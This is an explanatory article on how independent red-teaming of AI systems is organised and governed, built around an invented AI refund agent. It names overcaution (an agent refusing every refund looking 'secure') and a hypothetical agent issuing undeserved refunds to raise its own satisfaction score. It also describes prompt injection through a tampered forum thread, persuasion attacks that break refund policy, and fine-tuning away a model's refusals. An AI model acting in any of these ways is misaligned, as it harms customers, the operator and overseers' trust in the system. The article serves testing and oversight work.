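# Independent Red-Teaming of AI Systems: How It Is Organised, Carried Out and Governed

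## What independent red-teaming is

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses in a system by acting as an adversary or a difficult user would. Testers try to make the system do something it should not, such as leak private data or send money to the wrong person, so that somebody can fix the fault before it hurts anyone. Military planners developed the practice, and computer-security teams later adopted it. AI developers now apply it to language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and to AI agents, which use a language model to take actions as well as to write. Red-teaming is independent to the degree that the testers do not answer to the people who built the system.

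For its own tests, OpenAI took its definition of red-teaming from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can support their claims about safety. The report defines a red team exercise as an organised search for weak points in a plan, an organisation or a technology, often by people who try to think and work as an attacker would. Red-teamers disagree about how much the attacker matters. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, published by CSET, reports that participants generally agreed that the work uses adversarial methods, but some red-teamers objected that much safety testing involves no imagined enemy. A definition that includes difficult users as well as adversaries allows for both views, and confused or stubborn customers can cause failures that no criminal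 would look for.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) defines red-teaming as the "independent application" of critical-thinking techniques to somebody's plans and assumptions. In AI, specifying "independent" is still useful, because developers' own staff carry out much of what is called red-teaming.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army played in the early nineteenth century with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union. Intelligence agencies were more interested in having their own conclusions challenged. Israel set up a unit to argue against the prevailing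 view after its analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and the CIA created its Red Cell after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The US Navy set up an unusually durable red-teaming programme in the early 1970s to look for ways the Soviet Union could put American ballistic-missile submarines at risk. It was still running three decades later, when the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the field. The board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) attributes the programme's long life to steady funding, competent people, access to the details of the submarine programme, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside submarine management who could order changes. The board's chairman called the Defense Department's overall record with red teams "mixed at best".

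According to Majumdar and colleagues, red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. It spread to AI much later. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) reports that most AI red teams at the time were inside large industry and government laboratories. It raises the possibility of using an independent third party, but because of antitrust law rather than conflicts of interest.

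GPT-4 is an early case of a developer bringing in outsiders on some scale. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and that month began recruiting experts in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare to probe it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards), puts their number at more than 50. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, gives 41, perhaps because the higher figure covers everyone OpenAI consulted. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and the conclusion was that it probably could not yet. Although the testers were outsiders, OpenAI chose them and the subjects they tested, and it wrote up the results. It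 acknowledged that most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which had probably influenced what they probed.

A year after that recruitment began, the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, written in response, says that most of this "hacking" consisted of typing clever prompts, which is closer to stress-testing software than to what a cybersecurity red team does. In a footnote to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also worried that the term caused confusion and false assurance, but kept it for simplicity.

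### The refund agent and its parts

An invented example helps to keep the terms apart. A retailer runs an AI support agent that reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds of up to $500. The retailer rents the underlying model from a developer and has built everything else itself. "The refund agent" refers to the whole system, including the model.

The model, which reads and produces text, is at the centre of the system. Testers might test it alone by checking whether a moving story persuades it to approve a refund that the written policy rules out. The safeguards are the model's training to refuse certain requests, a filter on incoming mail, a monitor that flags odd patterns of payment, and the power to ban an account. Testers want to know what each safeguard catches and what gets past all of them.

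The harness is the software that runs the model. It holds the standing instructions, the memory of earlier messages, the rules for retrying after an error, and the control logic that is supposed to enforce the $500 limit. If the limit applies to each e-mail and not to each order, someone could get $900 by sending two e-mails about one $450 coat. Tools are the functions the agent can call, in this case an order look-up and a payment system. A tester will check whether the payment system verifies the amount or accepts whatever the agent sends. Connected data means the mailbox, the order records and the returns policy. The mailbox is the part most open to strangers, because anyone with an e-mail address can write to it. The last part is the people. A clerk approves the unusual cases, and a tester might ask whether the clerk reads them or approves 300 a day without reading them.

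Testing the model alone would miss most of these faults. This is Majumdar and colleagues' main complaint about how companies red-team AI, and Microsoft's experience gives it some support. According to the Frontier Model Forum, more than 20 Microsoft specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the product Microsoft was building on it, in weekly rounds with the safeguards in place. The second group started with a list of risks from the first and still found new ones.

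A test also needs a goal. Robustness means the system keeps working as intended when its inputs are odd or hostile. For example, the refund agent should reach the same decision whether a customer writes tidy English or forwards a chain of misspelt messages. Safety, as CSET uses the word, means reducing the harm that misuse or malfunction causes. An agent that tells a customer to keep using a recalled heater until the refund arrives has failed on safety, even though nobody attacked it. Security means defence against malicious actors, such as a fraudster seeking money or another customer's address. These goals overlap but call for different testers, because a fraud investigator may not think to check for dangerous advice about a recalled heater.

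Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it is universal if it works across many requests. A customer who persuades the refund agent to break its own rules has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a document or web page, to make the agent act against its user or operator. A customer can forward an invoice without knowing that a third party has planted such instructions in it.

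Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successes. If they send the refund agent 200 fraudulent e-mails and 6 of them produce a payment, the rate is 3 per cent. The chance of a loss is higher if a fraudster tries repeatedly. A fraudster who sends 20 such e-mails, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of success, gets at least one payment with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent.

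### Benchmarks, penetration tests, audits and certificates

People mistake several other practices for red-teaming. One is benchmark evaluation, which puts the same fixed set of questions to every system and scores the answers. For the refund agent, the retailer could take 1,000 old e-mails for which it knows the right decision, count how many the agent gets right, and track how the score changes, say from 950 last month to 970 this month. A red-teamer instead changes approach after each reply and looks for e-mails that nobody thought to include in the set. OpenAI did the two separately for GPT-4. Experts explored freely, while automated tests measured how often successive versions produced hate speech or advice on self-harm.

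The methods inform each other. Microsoft, for instance, used examples from its Bing Chat exercise as seeds for larger measurement sets. But red-teaming does not yield a safety score. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, concedes that red-teaming alone does not measure how likely or how severe a harmful output is. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

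In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system. At the retailer, they might look for an unpatched server or a weak password that opens the order database, and they could do this with the refund agent switched off. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) says that red-teamers instead begin by modelling who would attack and why, then map the weaknesses that person could use. An attacker who gets a refund for a coat they never bought, for example, may not have broken into any system. Neither method is better than the other. The *Red Team Definition* from The Cyber Scheme, a British body that certifies security testers, says some clients commission the wrong service for their needs because they believe red-teaming is "better".

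*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with principles, regulations or norms. Suppose the retailer has promised that a person reviews every refund above $200. An auditor would check the logs to see whether a person did, while a red-teamer would try to get a $300 refund past the reviewer. The auditor may also check whether the red-teaming took place, who did it and what happened to the findings.

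In certification, a certifier states that a product or organisation meets named requirements, based on a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against a standard or law. The certifier may require red-teaming; the *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) lists it as one requirement among others. A certificate for the refund agent would cover a particular version in a particular use, whereas a red team's report on the same version might only describe three ways to obtain fraudulent refunds from it.

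These distinctions are less clear in practice. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies that develop generative AI, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. It is therefore more useful for a buyer to ask what the testers will do than to rely on the name of the service.

### Who the tester answers to

Outside testers can be useful even when developers are honest. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like its attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, similarly says that third parties can confirm a company's claims, bring an independent method and add expertise. The harder issue is who controls the testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing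 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most advanced models largely decide what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

Independence involves four questions: who the tester reports to, who pays the tester, who chooses the method and who controls the report. These questions matter when, for example, a tester discovers a week before launch that an AI refund agent pays twice if a customer forwards an old e-mail.

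- If the tester reports to the head of the project, the person who would have to delay the launch also decides whether the finding counts.
- If the project pays, the tester's next contract may depend on how welcome this result is.
- If the project chose the method and limited it to fresh e-mails, the tester would never have found the fault.
- If the project controls the report, the retailer's directors may read a version without it.

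A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The table shows what is usual for six common arrangements, though individual contracts vary considerably. A redaction right, as used in the table, is a developer's contractual power to remove information from a tester's report before publication.

| Arrangement | Who the tester reports to | Who pays | Who chooses the method | Who controls the report |
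|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff testing | The manager of the team that built the system | The developer | The building team | The building team |
| Internal challenge function | A senior officer outside the building team | The developer | The function, within a remit from management | The developer, though the function can take findings to the top |
| Contracted experts | The developer's staff, under a contract | Usually the developer | The developer sets the topics; the experts devise the attacks | The developer, or the experts subject to a redaction right |
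| Embedded evaluators | Their own organisation, while working inside the developer | The developer or outside funders | Both sides, by negotiation | Both sides, by negotiation |
| Uninvited researchers | Their university or employer, or nobody | Grants, an employer or the researchers themselves | The researchers, within what public access allows | The researchers, at their own legal risk |
| Government institutes | A ministry or agency | Taxpayers | The institute, within the access the developer grants | The institute, within any agreement with the developer |

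An internal challenge function is a team inside the organisation, separate from the builders, that tests and disputes their claims. Its members are still employees, but they can have a different boss and the standing to change a decision, which bank supervisors call effective challenge. Payment and limits on publication can weaken the independence of outside testers who come by invitation. Kalkar and colleagues note that a company creates a conflict of interest when it commissions and pays for its own evaluation, and that evaluators who come in on a voluntary basis can still face limits on what they report.

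Embedded evaluators, the newest arrangement, are outside testers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting them in September 2026. This arrangement solves much of the access problem, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the work. They also worry that evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal.

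Nobody edits the findings of uninvited researchers, but they have only the access any customer has, and they can lose their accounts or face legal threats for probing a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) attributes calls for a legal safe harbour to these risks.

Government institutes look strongest in the table, but they differ greatly from one another. NAAIMES (2026), the international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the European Union and Kenya. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but according to the published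 record they ran no models. Adan and colleagues conclude that independence also requires the means to carry out and repeat a test and to keep the work going over time. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that considers only reporting lines and money, because a tester without its own computing power depends on whoever lends it some.

A red team can be too far from its sponsor as well as too close. The Defense Science Board warned that an organisation can "capture" its red team, and that a team can capture itself by trying to guess what its sponsor really wants. It also warned that a team too far from the decisions becomes one more critic on the sidelines. It settled on the phrase "independence with accountability". In one of its cases, a programme asked small groups of young officers and engineers to devise ways of defeating American missile defences without access to secret information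 about them. The groups built working countermeasures, several of which flew in tests. The Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

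## Deciding what to test and who should test it

In *Organization Matters*, practitioners describe starting with a guess about what could go wrong, then designing tests, attacking the system and proposing fixes. A guess such as "people might trick the refund agent" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. To make it testable, the retailer has to name the adversary, the asset they are after, the harm, the resources they have, and the decision that depends on the result. Security specialists call a description of the adversary, including their aims and means, a threat model.

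### A threat model for the refund agent

The adversary might be a customer who tries to persuade a service agent to break its rules for the customer's personal gain. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using an automated attacker that planned its persuasion around the company's policy. The attacker did better than standard jailbreaks and emotional manipulation.

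The adversary might also be a stranger. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a platform for attacking AI agents, includes a case in which an innocent user asks an agent to summarise a telecom forum thread. An attacker had tampered with the thread, and the agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded, then returned an ordinary-looking summary. The retailer needs a separate claim for this adversary, because checking whether customers are honest won't stop a stranger whose text reaches the agent through an honest customer's request.

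Suppose the retailer considers the dishonest customer first. The asset at risk is the retailer's money. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises red teams to estimate the value of each asset and the likelihood of an attack on it before they start. On that basis, the retailer would give the payment system much higher priority than the agent's tone of voice.

The harm has to be something a tester can observe. Testers can check a payment log if the harm is "the agent sends a refund to a destination the account does not authorise", but they will argue about every reply if it is "the agent behaves improperly". *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, uses observable harms. In one scenario, a friendly simulated customer wants to return a Bluetooth speaker she received as a gift. In the honest version, she asks for the refund on a gift card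 already on file. In the adversarial version, she tries to get a new gift card e-mailed to an outside address for the same order, and accepts the authorised card only if the agent refuses everything else. The honest version helps identify agents that refuse all refunds, which would otherwise look perfectly secure.

Researchers make very different assumptions about an adversary's resources. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found that some assume the adversary can only type prompts, while others assume the adversary can corrupt the training data or run heavy computations to search for an attack. The retailer's fraudster has only one customer account, one genuine order, the published returns policy and 20 e-mails.

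The retailer must decide whether to launch the agent without a clerk who checks every change of refund destination. Suppose 500 fraudsters make an attempt each month, each success costs the retailer $300 on average, and the clerk costs $3,000 a month. If the clerk would catch every fraud, hiring one saves money when more than 10 of the fraudsters, or 2 per cent, would otherwise succeed. The retailer can now restate its worry as a claim for testers to try to refute: a customer with one genuine order, the published policy and 20 e-mails has less than a 2 per cent chance of getting the agent to pay an unauthorised destination. If testers refute the claim, the retailer hires the clerk. The retailer should probably set the threshold below 2 per cent, because fraudsters share tricks that work and the number of monthly attempts could soon rise from 500 to 5,000.

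The instructions given to testers also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ran from a single line to several hundred words. They then launched 22,500 automated attacks on five models, varying only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm. The attackers were language models, so people may react differently, and a higher success rate does not mean that an exercise uncovered more kinds of fault. Still, the experiment supports the paper's conclusion that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The retailer could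 reasonably give one group of testers the precise claim and tell another group only to make the agent lose money.

### Capability, safeguards and comparison

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim that outside evaluators test, each of which needs a different set-up.

A capability claim is about what a system can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. For the refund agent, the claim might be that the model can work out unaided how to split a $900 refund into payments that each fall under the limit. Testers would give it the tools and time that a capable user would, and they would count refusals separately, since a model that refuses may still have the ability. Failure in a half-hearted test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the harness and budget can determine whether the ability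 appears.

A safeguard claim is about how well the protections hold against a particular attack, as in the claim about refund destinations. OpenAI's rule is that "safeguard testing should match the adversary". If the retailer expects organised fraudsters but tests with an employee typing rude messages, it won't learn whether the agent can withstand the fraudsters. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more money and time than a real attacker can make a weakness look more serious than it is.

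A comparison claim is a claim that one system does better than another under the same conditions. A retailer choosing between two models should keep the e-mails, tools, scoring and number of attempts the same for both. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, takes this approach when it measures "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. When METR expanded its task set and changed its testing software, it retested models under the new set-up. A shared set-up can understate what either system can do at its best, so the retailer should not treat the better model's score as the limit of what that model can do.

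OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has not settled how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. The retailer would need such a test if it worried that its agent might give undeserved refunds to raise the agent's customer-satisfaction score.

### What outsiders can be asked to do

Once the retailer has a claim, it can look for someone suited to test it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's external testing into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a capability or risk. OpenAI arranged several for GPT-5, on subjects including offensive hacking and deception. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its own tests and interpreted the results. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic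 tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request. The experts devised their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red-teaming. It now uses "red-teaming" to mean detailed stress-testing of particular safeguards, which is narrower than its use of the term for GPT-4. The distinction helps buyers. Experts working with a helpful-only model can estimate what it could do for a criminal, but they learn almost nothing about its safeguards because OpenAI has trained the refusals out of it.

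The Frontier Model Forum classifies outside work by its purpose instead. One purpose is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work. They can do this in several ways:

- They can repeat a test, which is most worthwhile when the result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If the retailer reports that 1.8 per cent of simulated fraudsters succeeded, against a limit of 2 per cent, somebody else should run the test again.
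- They can review the method. A reviewer might notice that all the simulated fraudsters wrote fluent English.
- They can review the whole argument from evidence to decision, which the Forum calls a holistic review. A reviewer might ask whether a quiet pilot in February says much about the week after Christmas.

Another purpose is robustness, in which outsiders check whether the developer's conclusions still hold when tested with different methods. This includes open-ended assessment, where the outsiders choose what to examine, and adversarial testing, which is close to what most people mean by red-teaming. The last purpose is supplementation, in which outsiders provide skills or staff the developer lacks. This can be very valuable, but it is the weakest of the three as an independent check. If a developer hires a virologist to help write its tests, the tests improve, but nobody outside has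 examined the developer's conclusions.

### When to check the method: gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so anyone can download and modify the model, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so they retrained it themselves. They trained one version to stop refusing, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

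Wallace and colleagues define their threat model unusually explicitly. The adversary has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The harm is that retraining raises gpt-oss to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the decision was whether to release the model. The retrained versions generally scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High capability, and only slightly above existing open models in biology. According to the paper, these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

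Few outsiders could have repeated this experiment because it used OpenAI's own training system. OpenAI instead asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. It declined to drop one imperfect biology test, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

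METR's own account (2025), which OpenAI reviewed before publication, shows how narrow the job was. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model extensively and released the result.

OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's tally comes to 8. The difference seems to come from METR's request for clear criteria for classing a model as High capability. OpenAI's model card lists the criteria as clarified. METR counted the request as only partly met, because OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them.

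The review was a sensible way to check whether the experiment fairly estimated the worst case. The reviewers could spot weaknesses in the design without using OpenAI's computers, and they did so early enough for OpenAI to fix them. They were much less able to judge whether the results justified the release, since they did not know what result would have stopped it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a methodology review can also miss mistakes made while running a test. SecureBio partly addressed this by running its own tests on a retrained version of the model.

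Outsiders should therefore review the method when only the developer has the resources to repeat the experiment, provided they see the data and transcripts while there is still time to change something. When an experiment is easy to repeat, a review is a poor substitute for repeating it. For example, sending another 200 simulated e-mails to the refund agent might take an afternoon.

### Is the scope too narrow?

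Some critics think the problems begin with what organisations choose to test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of this criticism, based on six public exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and 104 research papers. Many of the exercises had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time sometimes kept to whichever subject produced harmful answers most easily. Of the papers, 69 covered only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Every exercise uncovered problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

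The definitions still differ. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares widely used collections of attack prompts. AdvBench defines harm as a breach of the model's own safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A developer can therefore report good results on "harm" without saying much about the harms that concern a particular buyer.

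Majumdar and colleagues object to testing the model alone and propose red-teaming across seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, somebody would ask whether the retailer needs an AI agent to issue refunds or whether a web form would be enough. During maintenance, they would check what the agent does after the returns policy changes. At retirement, they would ask who still holds the customers' e-mails.

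In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whose interests red-teaming protects. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events, and they object that the public usually gets to test only systems that companies have already built. They cite the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. He relied on that advice, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Nobody had attacked the chatbot. The threat model for the refund agent would also miss this kind of harm to customers, because the only asset it covers is the retailer's money, so an agent that wrongly refused refunds to half of the honest customers could easily pass the test.

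A wider scope makes red-teaming harder and more expensive. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their programme would need tools that do not yet exist and cooperation across departments, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Sinha and colleagues add the cost of hiring specialists, such as psychologists for harms to mental health, and of supporting testers who have to read disturbing material.

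Practitioners disagree about how to respond. One security specialist told Singh and colleagues that much of what AI companies call red-teaming is routine checking that they should have done before release, and that red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". An industry safety practitioner defended the current approach as a stopgap because good evaluations of generative models did not yet exist. Sinha, who co-wrote the 2024 critique, and her colleagues now argue that AI red-teamers should adopt the habits of cybersecurity, including explicit threat models, agreed rules of engagement and tests of whole systems. None of the 99 papers they compared on AI red teams reported a planning stage before the attack, and none of the 69 on cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component. They acknowledge an opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security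 procedures could impose the wrong structure on a young field.

The critics are right that prompting a finished model misses many of the ways a system can hurt people. But much of the seven-stage programme is ordinary risk management, and calling all of it red-teaming would make the term even less precise. The retailer could instead keep each test narrow but have customers and support clerks help draw up a broad list of claims to test. At least one claim would then be about honest people who do not get their money back. The table lists who might test each kind of claim.

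| Question | Example for the refund agent | Suitable tester |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards hold against a particular adversary? | Can a dishonest customer redirect a refund? | Red-teamers who know fraud, attacking the whole system with its safeguards on |
| What can the system do at its best? | Can the model split a large refund to get under the limit? | Independent evaluators using their own methods, with refusals removed where necessary |
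| How useful or dangerous is the output in a specialist field? | Is its advice about a recalled heater safe? | Experts in that field, here a product-safety engineer |
| Which system does better? | Does a new model let through fewer frauds than the old one? | One team testing both under the same conditions |
| Is a reported result correct? | Is the success rate really 1.8 per cent, under a limit of 2? | An outside team that repeats the test |
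| Is an experiment that outsiders cannot repeat well designed? | Did the model's developer test retraining realistically? | Methodology reviewers with access to data and transcripts |
| Does the evidence justify the decision? | Can the retailer launch without a clerk? | An internal challenge function or outside reviewer who knows the threshold |
| Who suffers when nobody attacks? | Which honest customers fail to get refunds? | Customers, consumer groups and support clerks |
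| What has nobody thought of? | How else could the agent lose money? | A mixed group with an open brief, including people new to the system |

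## Setting up an internal challenge function

Members of an internal challenge function can start early and talk to the builders every day, which outsiders can rarely do. But they may have to delay or stop a launch their employer wants. Banks faced this problem well before AI developers did, and banking supervisors wrote down how they expected banks to handle it.

### Effective challenge

In banking, a "model" is usually a statistical method for estimating a quantity such as the share of borrowers who will default. Other people may notice a model's errors before its builders do. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises US national banks, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle of their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They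 said this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. A tester whose bonus depends on the refund agent going live by November has a reason to call a fault minor. The regulators suggested tying pay to the quality of reviews instead. They also warned against relying on the managers who use a model to challenge it, because managers rarely question results that suit them. A support manager whose bonus depends on short queues will complain if the refund agent passes too many e-mails to a clerk, but probably won't if it approves refunds too readily.

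Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business. For the refund agent, the reviewers between them have to understand both language models and payments. The developers are an important source of information, but the regulators said that reviewers should not treat them as an objective or sole source.

Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. It is easier to check afterwards than incentives or competence, because a bank can list the times a review led it to change a model. For the same reason, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", though separate reporting lines can support it. If a review found serious deficiencies, they expected the bank to stop using the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until it was fixed.

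On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and restates its conditions as expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change. In other respects it is looser. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They tell banks to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves.

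Even a bank therefore cannot treat the guidance as a rule for red-teaming its chatbot. Both versions draw on supervisors' experience and cite no experiment showing that the three conditions reduce losses. The conditions are still a good checklist because each can fail while the others hold. For example, a team can be highly skilled and well paid but change nothing because nobody has to listen to it.

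### Three lines of defence

Many companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line builds and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line, usually a risk or compliance team, gives the first line expert help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. At the retailer, the first line is the engineers behind the refund agent. The second is a fraud-risk team that tests the engineers' claim about unauthorised refunds, and the third is an auditor who asks whether the fraud-risk team had enough time and authority to test it.

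The scheme spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found no public evidence that large technology companies or smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, and described how they could.

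In Schuett's version, responsibility in the first line starts with the person who leads a research project or product and rises to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer, because splitting it between executives would dilute it. A chief risk officer heads the second line. The large technology companies already had internal audit teams, but these tended to neglect harms to society, so the companies could add AI specialists to them. Most laboratories had no internal audit and would have to give at least one person the job.

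Red-teaming can belong to any of the three lines. Schuett suggests that the first line could use penetration tests to find its own weaknesses, second-line experts could advise on good red-teaming practice, and the third line could commission a red team to find what the others had missed. One team will struggle to do all of these jobs. Testers who have helped engineers repair the refund agent will find it awkward to tell the board that the repair is inadequate. Schuett also advises against making technical safety or ethics teams the second line, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing the company's risks.

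There is little evidence that the scheme works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but perceived risk is a weak measure and the sample is small. Critics say that second-line staff often sit too close to the people making money, lack the skill to argue with them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra lines can also make everyone feel that somebody else is watching. Schuett replies that results depend mostly on how a company sets the scheme up. That is plausible, but it makes the scheme hard to test, since a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation.

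### The design choices

The reporting line usually gets the most attention. A head of challenge who reports to a chief risk officer or the chief executive can criticise a product without criticising their own boss's work. But engineers may stop mentioning half-finished ideas to someone who writes reports for senior management, and the function then learns about design decisions too late to change them. Under the 2026 bank guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than the organisation chart. The retailer could have its testers report to the head of risk but sit in on the engineers' weekly meetings.

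If a project pays for each of its own reviews, its managers may be tempted to buy fewer after a bad one. A fixed annual budget, approved outside the product teams, removes that temptation. The Defense Science Board attributed the long life of the Navy's submarine programme partly to steady funding. But a fixed budget doesn't grow with the number of launches. If the retailer plans for 4 launches and then makes 12, each gets a third of the planned testing time. One solution is a fixed core budget plus a charge for every extra launch, with the charge set by a formula that project managers cannot negotiate.

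People hired from among the builders know where the weak points are, but they may be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues, especially if they hope to go back. Outsiders have fewer loyalties but need months to learn the system. Schuett expects that AI companies will struggle to hire people who already know both AI and risk management, and will have to train AI experts in risk or risk experts in AI. A team probably needs both AI experts and risk experts.

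The right to see unreleased systems matters because findings are easiest to act on before launch. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and a model can do damage during that internal use. The objections are that more people could leak a valuable secret, and that testers may waste weeks on a version the developers then discard. Testers also need to know which systems exist before they can ask to see them. Banks commonly keep an inventory of every model in use or under development, and a challenge function could ask for the same.

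People often disagree about whether the function should be able to delay a launch. Suppose testers find that 6 per cent of simulated fraudsters get an unauthorised refund. On the retailer's earlier figures, launching without a clerk would cost about $9,000 a month, three times what the clerk costs. The testers need the power to require the clerk, but they don't need to stop this launch. Requiring the clerk resembles the "tight constraints" that bank supervisors allowed in 2011.

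Some faults justify stopping a launch, but if the challenge function can only advise, staff may have no time for its advice in launch week. But people with a veto take the blame for harm they let through and seldom for benefits they held up, so they may say no too often. A veto may also lead executives to stop thinking about safety themselves. A reasonable compromise is to let the function hold a launch for, say, ten working days, and to allow only a named executive to lift the hold, in writing, with a copy to the board.

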